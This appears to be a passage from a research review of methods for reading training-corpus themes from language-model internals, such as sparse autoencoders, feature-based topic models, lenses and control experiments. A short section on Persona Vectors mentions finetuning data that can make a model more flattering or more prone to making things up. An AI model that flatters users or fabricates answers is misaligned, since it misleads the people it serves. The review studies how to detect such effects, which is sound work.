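Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, keep the topic model but replace the word counts with feature counts. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and apply a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features to the hidden states of layer 10. The count for feature i in document d is

c(d, i) = number of tokens in d where the activation of i is above qᵢ

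The threshold qᵢ is the 80th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations on the text used to train the autoencoder. If the threshold for a marriage feature is 3.0 and its activations in a short note are 0, 1.2, 3.4, 0 and 5.0, the count is 2.

Before fitting the topic model, the researchers discard features whose labels concern programming, mathematics, grammar, formatting or very common words. They also discard features active on more than 1% of the autoencoder's training data or in more than 90% of the documents, which leaves about 8,750. The topics were poor without this filtering, but discarding programming features would be a strange choice for a language model's training corpus, where code may be one of the largest components.

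LDA can then treat the features as if they were words. Zheng and colleagues also adapted two newer topic models: the Embedded Topic Model, which represents topics as vectors, and BERTopic, which clusters similar documents. They describe each topic with either the labels of its top features or a one-sentence summary written by a language model.

They tested the method on eight collections, from 2,398 poems to 32,659 summaries of bills in the US Congress. The others were newsgroup posts, Wikipedia articles, news stories, business reviews, short Reddit comments and creative writing. They compared the three feature-based models with their word-based counterparts and with two other neural topic models.

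For the main comparison, GPT-4.1 read a document along with the topics that two models had assigned to it, and chose the topics that described the document better. There were 100 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess, with an average of 1500. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons. These are the scores for LDA on five of the collections:

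| Collection | Words, top terms | Features, top terms | Words, summary | Features, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional bills | 1763 | 1571 | 1578 | 1638 |
| Wikipedia | 1575 | 1641 | 1551 | 1628 |
| Poems | 1573 | 1662 | 1522 | 1536 |
| Reddit comments | 1442 | 1728 | 1452 | 1630 |
| Stories | 1545 | 1813 | 1439 | 1674 |

Across all eight collections and both kinds of description, feature-based models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their lead was largest on the poems, comments and stories. Zheng and colleagues had expected these texts to be difficult because they are short or abstract; in a seven-word comment, for example, LDA has very few words to count.

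Part of the lead comes from the format, because a list of phrases is easier to understand than a list of words. For LDA, the feature version's average lead on the three difficult collections falls from 214 points with top terms to 142 with summaries, which is still substantial.

The instructions also favoured features somewhat, because the judge had to consider a text's mood and style as well as its subject, and features can describe mood and style directly. A study with 68 people on the Wikipedia articles and poems produced similar rankings (correlations with GPT-4.1 were between 0.76 and 0.95), but these people had the same instructions. The results are therefore good evidence that features describe a text more fully, and weaker evidence that they identify its subject better.

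### Where words still do well

The bills provide the clearest evidence for using words rather than features. With top terms, LDA on words would win about 75% of its comparisons with LDA on features. Zheng and colleagues think the judge preferred precise keywords to vaguer feature labels. Legislation uses a fairly fixed vocabulary, so a bill's words are good evidence of its subject.

Word-based models also had the most coherent topics on all five of the standard collections, according to GPT-4.1's ratings of how closely each topic's top terms were related. The feature-based models came first on the three difficult ones. On the newsgroup posts, BERTopic on words produced topics that corresponded better to the actual newsgroups than any of the feature-based models did, with a purity of 0.65 against 0.56 for the best of them. (Purity is high when most documents in a topic belong to the same category.)

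Features may also find topics that words miss. On the bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the feature topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with some word topic, meaning that they were prominent in much the same documents. On the poems and Reddit comments, hardly any did, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that these topics are new. The same calculation for two runs of LDA on words would help test this conclusion, because LDA's topics vary considerably with the random seed. But they vary about as much on the standard collections as on the difficult ones, so random variation probably doesn't explain the whole contrast.

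For example, both versions of LDA assigned a religious topic to Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". The word-based version's other topics were broad poetic themes, while the feature-based version's were history and civic life, and race and cultural identity. The feature-based version describes the poem much better. However, Gemma may have learned about this famous poem or its historical setting during training, in which case some of the description comes from Gemma's training corpus rather than the collection of poems.

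The autoencoder's labels can also bring in outside material. One of the top features in a topic about the Armenian genocide had a label about Azerbaijani culture, "particularly music and instruments". Zheng and colleagues use a language model to remove up to two features that don't fit from each topic.

Counting features also takes much more computing power than counting words. The researchers could process 7.6 Wikipedia articles, or about 20,000 tokens, a second on an Nvidia H200, a processor designed for AI. At that speed, a single processor would need more than five months to process the 286 billion tokens of the Pile. A sample would be enough to estimate how common a theme is, but not to find every document that contains it.

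### Features that count well and features that have good labels

Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, train the autoencoder on the collection they want to study, so that its features suit that collection. A ready-made model from Nvidia first converts each document into a single vector, called an embedding. The autoencoder then breaks these vectors into features, and LDA uses the feature activations in place of word counts.

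Joh and Yu compared the resulting topics with categories that people had assigned to the documents. The table gives the micro-F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and gives every document assignment equal weight:

| Topic model | Newsgroup posts | Scientific abstracts | Reuters news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on words | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Best neural topic model | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| LDA on features | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

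All the neural models that use embeddings received the same ones, so the feature version's lead on the newsgroup posts isn't just the result of better embeddings. The lead may be slightly inflated, because Joh and Yu averaged over autoencoder settings they had seen work well on these collections. On the Reuters stories, where a few of the 47 categories are very common, LDA on words came first, but the feature version was slightly ahead (0.21 against 0.20) on a score that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

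More surprisingly, the features most useful for estimating proportions often have poor labels. Joh and Yu tested the labels in much the same way as Matthews and colleagues, but with 60 documents per feature. In an autoencoder with 2,048 features for the newsgroup posts, increasing the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.66 but reduced the number of features with reliable labels from 721 to 282. Keeping only the features with reliable labels generally made the estimates of topic proportions worse.

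Their method, MonoTM, therefore estimates each document's mixture of topics from all the features, but describes the topics using only those with reliable labels. This is reasonable, but an analyst may then use features without reliable labels to report that 12% of a corpus concerns marriage. Joh and Yu looked at the features strongly associated with a topic but missing from its description. In the Reuters stories, about 71% of these seemed to concern format, style or numbers. Leaving those out of the description probably does little harm to a study of themes.

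They also compared the names that different methods gave to the same topics. For a newsgroup category on miscellaneous politics, the name based on word lists was "Gun rights", while MonoTM's was "American culture wars", which also covers the posts on sexuality and morality. For the Reuters category on crude oil, a language model that had read a sample of documents produced "Ecuador oil crisis", while MonoTM produced "OPEC oil market". "Ecuador oil crisis" probably fits some of the sampled stories but not the whole category, a common risk with small samples. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often MonoTM's names are better.

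### Features compared with a language model that reads the text

Jiang and colleagues, who found the pairings of features in the Pile, also compared feature analysis with using a language model to read the documents and describe their contents. To find differences between two collections, they calculate the share of documents in each collection in which a feature is active, then subtract one share from the other. If a wealth feature is active in 30% of one collection and 12% of another, the difference is 18 percentage points.

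The first tests used collections with a known difference. For descriptions of films from different genres, the features scored 0.75 and the language model scored 0.90, where 1 means the answer matched the genre. For answers rewritten in different tones, the features scored 0.80 and the language model 0.78. So when one obvious difference separates two collections, asking a language model may work as well as using features, or better.

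Features did better in a more complicated comparison, where researchers looked for what distinguished one chatbot's answers from those of nine others. The differences suggested by the features were larger on average when another language model checked them. For Grok-4, however, features and one of the two language-model methods led to almost the same main finding, that Grok-4 invites further conversation more often. The gap between Grok-4 and the next chatbot was 46.3 percentage points using the feature-based description and 46.1 using the other.

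The comparison of several chatbots took 3.5 million tokens with features and more than 25 million with either language-model method. Comparing only two models took 0.7 million tokens with features and 1.3 to 1.7 million with the other methods. The feature method uses fewer tokens mostly because a document's features can be reused, since they stay the same whatever the analyst compares it with. Token counts don't translate directly into money, though, because more than two thirds of the feature method's tokens in the larger comparison went through a model with 70 billion weights.

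The most relevant test for associations such as the one between marriage and wealth involved rare combinations. The researchers added ten artificial texts to 990 from the Pile. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, while others discussed baseball rules in slang or gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. They then ranked pairs of features by a normalised version of PMI and ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". This method recovered the artificial combinations. The language model found them in some runs but missed them in others, although only the order of the texts had changed.

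Features can help find combinations that appear in only 1% of documents, which a person or a language model reading the corpus can easily overlook. But an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about two billion possible pairs, and someone has to look through the top candidates to see which are meaningful.

Features are also useful for finding documents by style. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding search returned a text about loops, while a feature search returned a text that repeated the same French words. Features could also group solutions to mathematics problems by style of reasoning, whereas embeddings grouped them by subject. Features generally worked best on material similar to the chat data used to train the autoencoder. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project, reports that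 neither features nor embeddings could recover the labelled emotions in a set of tweets.

In all these studies, an existing model processes documents it wasn't specially trained on. Joh and Yu train a new autoencoder, but they don't change the model that produces their embeddings. The results therefore support using features to describe text, but they don't show that a model trained on that text would learn the same themes.

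### From the text to its effect on a model

Jiang and colleagues also studied a sample of 10,000 examples from the public set of prompts and answers used to finetune Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the words "I hope it is correct". The language-model reader had not detected this.

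They then gave new prompts to Tulu 3 and found that it had learned the phrase. Tulu 3 was more likely to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it even for programming problems. A related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never used the phrase. The features came from a different model and could only suggest what to test, so the evidence that training had an effect comes from Tulu 3's answers. Counting common phrases in the training answers might also have revealed the phrase, because its wording is always the same.

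*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's hidden states before finetuning to try to predict how the finetuning will affect it. To find a direction for a trait such as flattery, the researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the two average hidden states. They measure how far each training answer lies along this direction, then subtract the same measurement for the answer the model would have given on its own.

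A dataset with a higher average difference tends to produce a larger increase in the trait. The subtraction matters because training on a flattering answer won't change a model much if the model would have written an equally flattering one anyway.

The method also works to some extent on individual examples. In a collection of real conversations, it flagged some that a language model judging the text had missed. Training on examples of romantic role-play could make a model more flattering, and training on answers to vague questions could make it more likely to make things up. A reader might notice nothing wrong with these conversations, because their effect depends on the model as well as the text. The lists of numbers that made a model prefer cats are an extreme case.

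In this case, hidden states provide useful information even to an analyst who has all the text. But the analyst has to choose the trait beforehand, and the result predicts one model's behaviour rather than describing the themes in the data.

### Maps from word counts

A pattern found in hidden states may also be one that word counts would have revealed. Cities are a good test case because we know their positions. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, asked whether models arrange cities and countries as they are on a map. The models they tested contained limited geographic information, and the larger ones contained the most. The researchers suggested that this knowledge could come from indirect co-occurrence, for example when texts mention each of two towns with the same river.

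*World Properties without World Models* (2026) looked for the same information in word vectors. Vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while vectors for places further west were closer to those for words associated with American cities and universities, such as "Anaheim" and "Purdue". Similarity to individual words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words directly indicates either coordinate.

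A correlation of 0.45 explains only about 20% of the variation, but a probe can combine many such words. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues, who predicted a map-like arrangement of American states from co-occurrence alone.

These findings suggest that an analyst with the corpus could find much of the map without a language model, and that a successful probe is poor evidence that a model has inferred where places are. They don't suggest that the map comes from anything other than training text. The spellings also show how indirect the evidence can be. A probe for wealth could similarly succeed by detecting formal language or aristocratic titles.

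Studies of themes could use the same check by training simple word vectors on the corpus and applying the same probe to them and to the model's hidden states. If the probe did equally well on both, word co-occurrence would be enough to explain the theme. The novels used for *GPT and Prejudice* would suit this well because an ordinary computer could process them.

### What each method provides

The last row of this table is for an analyst who has a model trained on the corpus but not the corpus itself.

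| Method | Themes | Proportions | Source documents | Effects on a model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts and search indexes | Only those the analyst searches for | Yes, for the chosen words | Yes | No | Full text |
| OLMoTrace | No | No | Yes, if the wording is the same | No | Full text and the model's output |
| Topic models on words | Yes | Estimates | Yes | No | Full text or a sample |
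| Topic models on features | Yes, including mood and style | Estimates | Yes | No | Full text or a sample, a ready-made model and an autoencoder |
| Feature comparisons by Jiang and colleagues | Yes, including rare combinations | Share of documents in which a feature is active | Yes | Only with further tests on the model | Full text or a sample, a ready-made model and an autoencoder |
| Language model that reads the text | Yes, but may miss rare ones | Rough estimates | Only those it has read | No | A sample and a language model |
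| *Persona Vectors* | No, only chosen traits | No | Flags training examples | Predicts them | Finetuning data and the model's weights |
| Hidden states of a model trained on the corpus | Possibly, with a control model | Not reliably | Not so far | Yes, with a control model | The model's weights |

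## Tests of whether the tool itself creates the themes

An analyst who has a model but not its training corpus depends heavily on the tool that makes the hidden states readable. Autoencoders and some lenses are themselves trained. They start from random weights or a random sample and learn from text that somebody chose. To find out how much the tool contributes to a theme, researchers change only one part of the analysis and check whether the theme remains.

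### Models that have learned nothing

The most drastic change is to remove the training corpus. Heap and colleagues did this in their comparison of trained and random Pythia models, first published as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- the model before its first training step
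- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the trained model, but with a new random vector every time a token appears

The last version is a noise control, because the model can't recognise a token from one appearance to the next.

They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text for each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each sampled feature, then used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of passages. The noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random models' scores largely overlapped, especially in the bigger models, but in the smallest ones the random versions did noticeably worse.

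The noise control suggests why random models do so well. A token such as "Christian" always enters the model as the same vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing what distinguishes it from other tokens' vectors. The autoencoder finds the recurring pattern, and the language model used for labeling gives it a sensible label. That label comes entirely from the input text and the labeling model.

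One feature from a fully random model responded to "Christian". Two of its top three passages were about the fairy tales of Hans Christian Andersen, and the third was about Christian leaders. The feature's label described nouns "often related to religion or technology". An analyst who read only the label might list religion among the themes of the model's training corpus, although the model had none. Another feature, from a model before its first training step, responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes.

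These examples also point to a difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Christian" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "bride", "wedding", "dowry" and "proposal" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, but in random models it tends to stay low.

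The noise control's features also had high entropy, because they responded to many unrelated tokens, so high entropy isn't enough by itself. Only the trained models had features that responded to a wide range of tokens and still fitted their labels well. This suggests that in a study of themes, a feature for marriage should respond to many different words that the label "marriage" covers.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show that training produced the features found in trained models, not that those features are meaningless. Other measurements do distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the individual numbers of hidden states, without an autoencoder.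 A feature counted as found if it scored at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The search found none of the features in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B.

This result is encouraging, but the study used one set of random weights per model and a different method. The result of an untrained control evidently depends on the analysis, so a researcher can't rely on one from another study.

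### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder stayed at its random starting values, so each feature responded to a random direction in the hidden states. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity with their starting values had to stay at or above 0.8.

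The soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 on a test of its labels, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. It also came close on tests of how well single features identify a concept and how precisely features can edit a fact. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on these tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, however, because training can still change its directions substantially. A hidden state in this model has 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large, two random directions are almost at right angles. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can therefore still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With one common design, the soft-frozen version accounted for 79% of the variance in the hidden states, compared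 with 85% for the fully trained version and 58% and 60% for the two stricter ones.

Even so, about 30% of the features with a random encoder had label scores above 0.7, much as random directions in BERT showed clear patterns. A theme found this way may still come from the training corpus, because a random direction in a trained model's hidden states can reflect something the model learned.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

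A milder test changes only the autoencoder's random starting weights and keeps its design, the model and the text the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Separate autoencoders number their features differently, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize their total similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

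The autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, which were four times as large, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its nearest partner in the second autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words and had a label that scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to show how large the difference can be. An analyst using the first autoencoder could have reported legal citations as a theme, while one using the second might have found no single feature for them.

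A different seed can also change how two themes seem to be connected. Suppose that the hidden state for a text about a dowry is exactly the sum of the hidden states for a wedding and a bank. Two invented autoencoders both reconstruct all three perfectly:

| Text | Active features in autoencoder A | Active features in autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| A wedding | Marriage | Marriage |
| A bank | Wealth | Wealth |
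| A dowry | Marriage and wealth | Dowry |

An analyst who looks for features that activate together will find a link between marriage and wealth only in A, while one who looks for single features that combine two concepts, as in the map of the nineteenth-century novels, will find it only in B. The model and its corpus are the same in both cases.

The information is still in the hidden states, though, and later work suggests that different seeds mostly divide it up differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lan and colleagues found that the features of separate autoencoders cover similar spaces even when the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features add little to the reconstruction and cluster in small regions of the space that do reappear from seed to seed. If so, a theme measured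 over a group of related features should be more repeatable than any single feature.

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in autoencoders that were smaller, trained for longer, or used an older sparsity penalty instead of top-k. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for small autoencoders with the older penalty on GPT-2.

Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data reconstructed hidden states nearly as well. But only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features learned from 500 million, and only 29% did at 50 million. Label scores didn't reveal this problem, since they were sometimes better for autoencoders trained on less data.

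This is a concern for small corpora. The 37 novels contain 7.6 million tokens, so an autoencoder that saw each token once would be near the bottom of this range. A small model may need less data than Gemma, but nobody has reported how many of the 523 features matched to concepts in the novels would reappear with another seed.

### The text used to fit the tool

An autoencoder also depends on the text used to produce the hidden states it is trained on. A 2024 Alignment Forum post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, reports an early test of this. The researchers trained two autoencoders on hidden states from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the Pile for one and chatbot conversations for the other. On conversations, the chat autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variance and the Pile autoencoder for 75%. On the Pile, the result was reversed.

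The gap between the chat and Pile autoencoders was much wider for the concept of refusal. The researchers took the average difference between the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, a direction that indicates whether the model is about to refuse, and tried to rebuild it from a few features. A single feature from the chat autoencoder did better than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. One of the Pile autoencoder's three most relevant features responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

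They also trained autoencoders on the base model, which had no chat training. The one fitted on conversations rebuilt the direction better than an autoencoder fitted to the chat model on the Pile. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about training data by comparing lists of features, because the analyst's choice of fitting text made more difference here than the model's chat training. The evidence comes from one concept in one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination, so the result might differ elsewhere.

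Even the choice of passages from a single text affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared randomly chosen hidden states with a set chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied set gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstructions. An analyst who wants readable themes might prefer the varied set, but it overrepresents the unusual parts of the fitting text.

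Lenses can have the same weakness. The ordinary logit lens has no fitting text because it applies the model's own output matrix directly. Newer lenses first apply a transformation, learned from a sample of text, that makes the hidden state more like one from the final layer. The Jacobian lens, for example, averages over many texts how a small change in a middle layer affects the final one.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states from Qwen3.5-9B. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the top token at layer 26 was "London" with the English lens and the Chinese word for London with the Chinese lens.

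To see whether two different words came from the same underlying pattern, He and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the rows of the model's output matrix, where each token has one row. "London" and its Chinese translation can then share a feature, and this feature doesn't depend on the text used to fit either lens. For each lens, they identified the feature that contributed most to the top token's score. The results for 80 prompts were:

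| Layer | Different top token | Same dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 26% |
| 24 | 66% | 70% |
| 26 | 51% | 75% |
| 29 | 62% | 70% |

Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 hardly changed these figures. On another model, Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues found that two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed about the top token in 1% to 10% of cases, whereas an English and a Chinese lens disagreed in 64% to 100%.

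The language of the words a lens gives is therefore poor evidence of the language a model uses internally, though some researchers have used it that way. The results are less damaging for themes, because "London" in two languages is the same subject. From layer 24 on, the two lenses usually gave the same dominant feature, but some of that agreement comes from prompts where they also gave the same word. When the words differed, the dominant feature was the same in only 44% of cases on Qwen. At layer 21, both the word and the dominant feature usually differed between the lenses, so a theme read from that layer could easily come from the text used to fit the lens.

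A lens fitted on nineteenth-century novels might favour their vocabulary even when applied to a model trained on something else. Analysts can test for this by refitting the lens on unrelated text and reading the same hidden states.

### Concepts that never get a feature

A tool can leave out themes as well as add them. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the data and on how many features were available.

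The researchers found that, roughly, a concept probably gets its own feature if it appears at least once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. The largest autoencoder used about 12 million of its 34 million features, so its threshold was around one appearance in 12 million tokens. An autoencoder would need about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the same rule applied to the novels, an autoencoder with 32,768 features in use would tend to miss concepts that appear fewer than about 230 times in the 7.6 million tokens.

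A theme could be common in the model's training corpus and still have no feature if the analyst fitted the autoencoder on text that rarely mentions it. The 2024 post gives this as a likely reason for the poor result with the Pile, where harmful requests to a chatbot are rare.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency affects whether an autoencoder recovers it, using artificial data in which they knew all the true features. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features appeared in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder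 recovered nearly all of them, but the other three still recovered almost none, so rarity explains only part of the failure.

Adding features to an autoencoder helps it capture rare concepts but can worsen feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have one feature for marriage, while a larger one has separate features for proposals, weddings and married life. An analyst who counts features would then conclude that marriage is three times as prominent, even though the corpus hasn't changed.

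Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature for words that start with the letter L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one already includes the information about the first letter. Similarly, a marriage feature might activate on "wedding" and "bride" but not on "dowry", which has its own feature. An analysis would then miss the link between marriage and wealth in the passages that express it most directly. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often had less of it than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

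### A tool with a different objective

If two tools work on different principles and find the same theme, the theme is less likely to be an artefact of either tool. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) proposes independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from the 1990s, as a less compute-intensive companion to autoencoders.

ICA rescales the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for the set of directions along which their values look least like a bell curve. Values along a random direction usually form something close to a bell curve, because each is the sum of many small influences. Along a direction for weddings, however, most values would be near zero and a few would be very large.

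Liu and Han fitted ICA on one million hidden states per layer, whereas each autoencoder in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. They report that ICA recovers many directions that autoencoders also find, and some that no single autoencoder feature captures well. ICA was also competitive with public autoencoders at identifying concepts from a few components.

ICA doesn't train a dictionary of features, but it still has to be fitted to text, in this case a sample of the Pile. It can find at most as many directions as a hidden state has numbers, which leaves little room for rare themes. The search also doesn't always converge. On GPT-2 Small, it produced acceptable results for 10 of 12 layers after several adjustments, and for only 2 without them. Agreement between ICA and an autoencoder wouldn't show that a theme came from training. ICA searches for directions whose values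 are far from a bell curve, and a direction that responds only to the token "Christian" meets that criterion, so both tools would probably find it in a model with random weights.

### Testing a link between marriage and wealth

These experiments suggest how an analyst could test a claim such as "this corpus ties marriage to wealth". Suppose the corpus is the 37 novels and we have a model trained on them. We settle on one measurement before looking at any results.

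We first train a probe to detect wealth, using labelled sentences that never mention marriage. Then we write 200 pairs of neutral sentences, such as "She married in June" and "She travelled in June". None of them comes from the novels or mentions money. We define the gap as the probe's average score on the marriage sentences minus its average on the others. If the model links marriage with wealth, the gap should be positive.

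We then repeat the measurement with five training seeds for each kind of model. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the analysis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Models trained on the novels | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Untrained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Models trained on sermons and travel books | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Models trained on the novels, shuffled labels | −0.06 to 0.06 in 95% of trials |

**Untrained models.** A gap near zero in untrained models means that the sentences and the model's design don't produce the link by themselves. A gap of 0.25 would probably mean that the marriage sentences share words with the probe's examples of wealth, such as "house" or "settled", and we would need to rewrite them.

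The comparison corpus of sermons and travel books comes from the same period and has the same total length as the novels. Models trained on it also have a positive gap, so part of the link is common to other English of the time. The rest appears to be specific to the novels. If both groups had a gap of 0.30, the link would be real but not specific to the novels. We also have to check that the probes work equally well in both groups.

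All five models trained on the novels, each with a different random seed, have a larger gap than any of the five trained on the other corpus. If the corpus made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. If the gaps for the novels had ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, a result from any single model would have been unreliable.

To test whether chance patterns in the probe explain the gaps, we shuffle the wealth labels among its training sentences, train a new probe and recalculate the gaps, repeating this several hundred times. The real gaps are far outside the resulting range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But shuffling can't detect whether the probe has learned something other than wealth. If the training sentences about wealth are also more formal, the probe may respond to formality, and weddings may simply be a formal subject. A second probing set with plain sentences about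 wealth would help rule this out.

**Neutral input text.** Because the sentences don't mention money, the gap must come from the model or the probe. A gap that appeared only with sentences such as "She married for money" would mostly reflect the input text.

Finally, we count how often marriage and wealth appear in the same passages, relative to chance, in the novels and in the other corpus. If the association is stronger in the novels, the count supports the result from the hidden states. If it isn't, we should read a sample of passages before rejecting the result, because a count can miss indirect references to wealth. If we find no association by reading either, the probe most likely created it. If the association is strong in the text but there is no gap in the models, the models may be too small or the probe may have missed it.

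Using autoencoder features instead of a probe would require more runs. For each model, an analyst would need to fit several autoencoders with different seeds and on at least two different texts. The measurement should cover all the features related to wealth, since any single feature might not appear with a different seed.

When the corpus is secret, the analyst cannot do the count, and the control with another corpus becomes much rougher. The analyst can compare the model with one from a different company, but the two will differ in design and finetuning as well as in training text, so the training corpus would be only one of several possible reasons for a larger gap.
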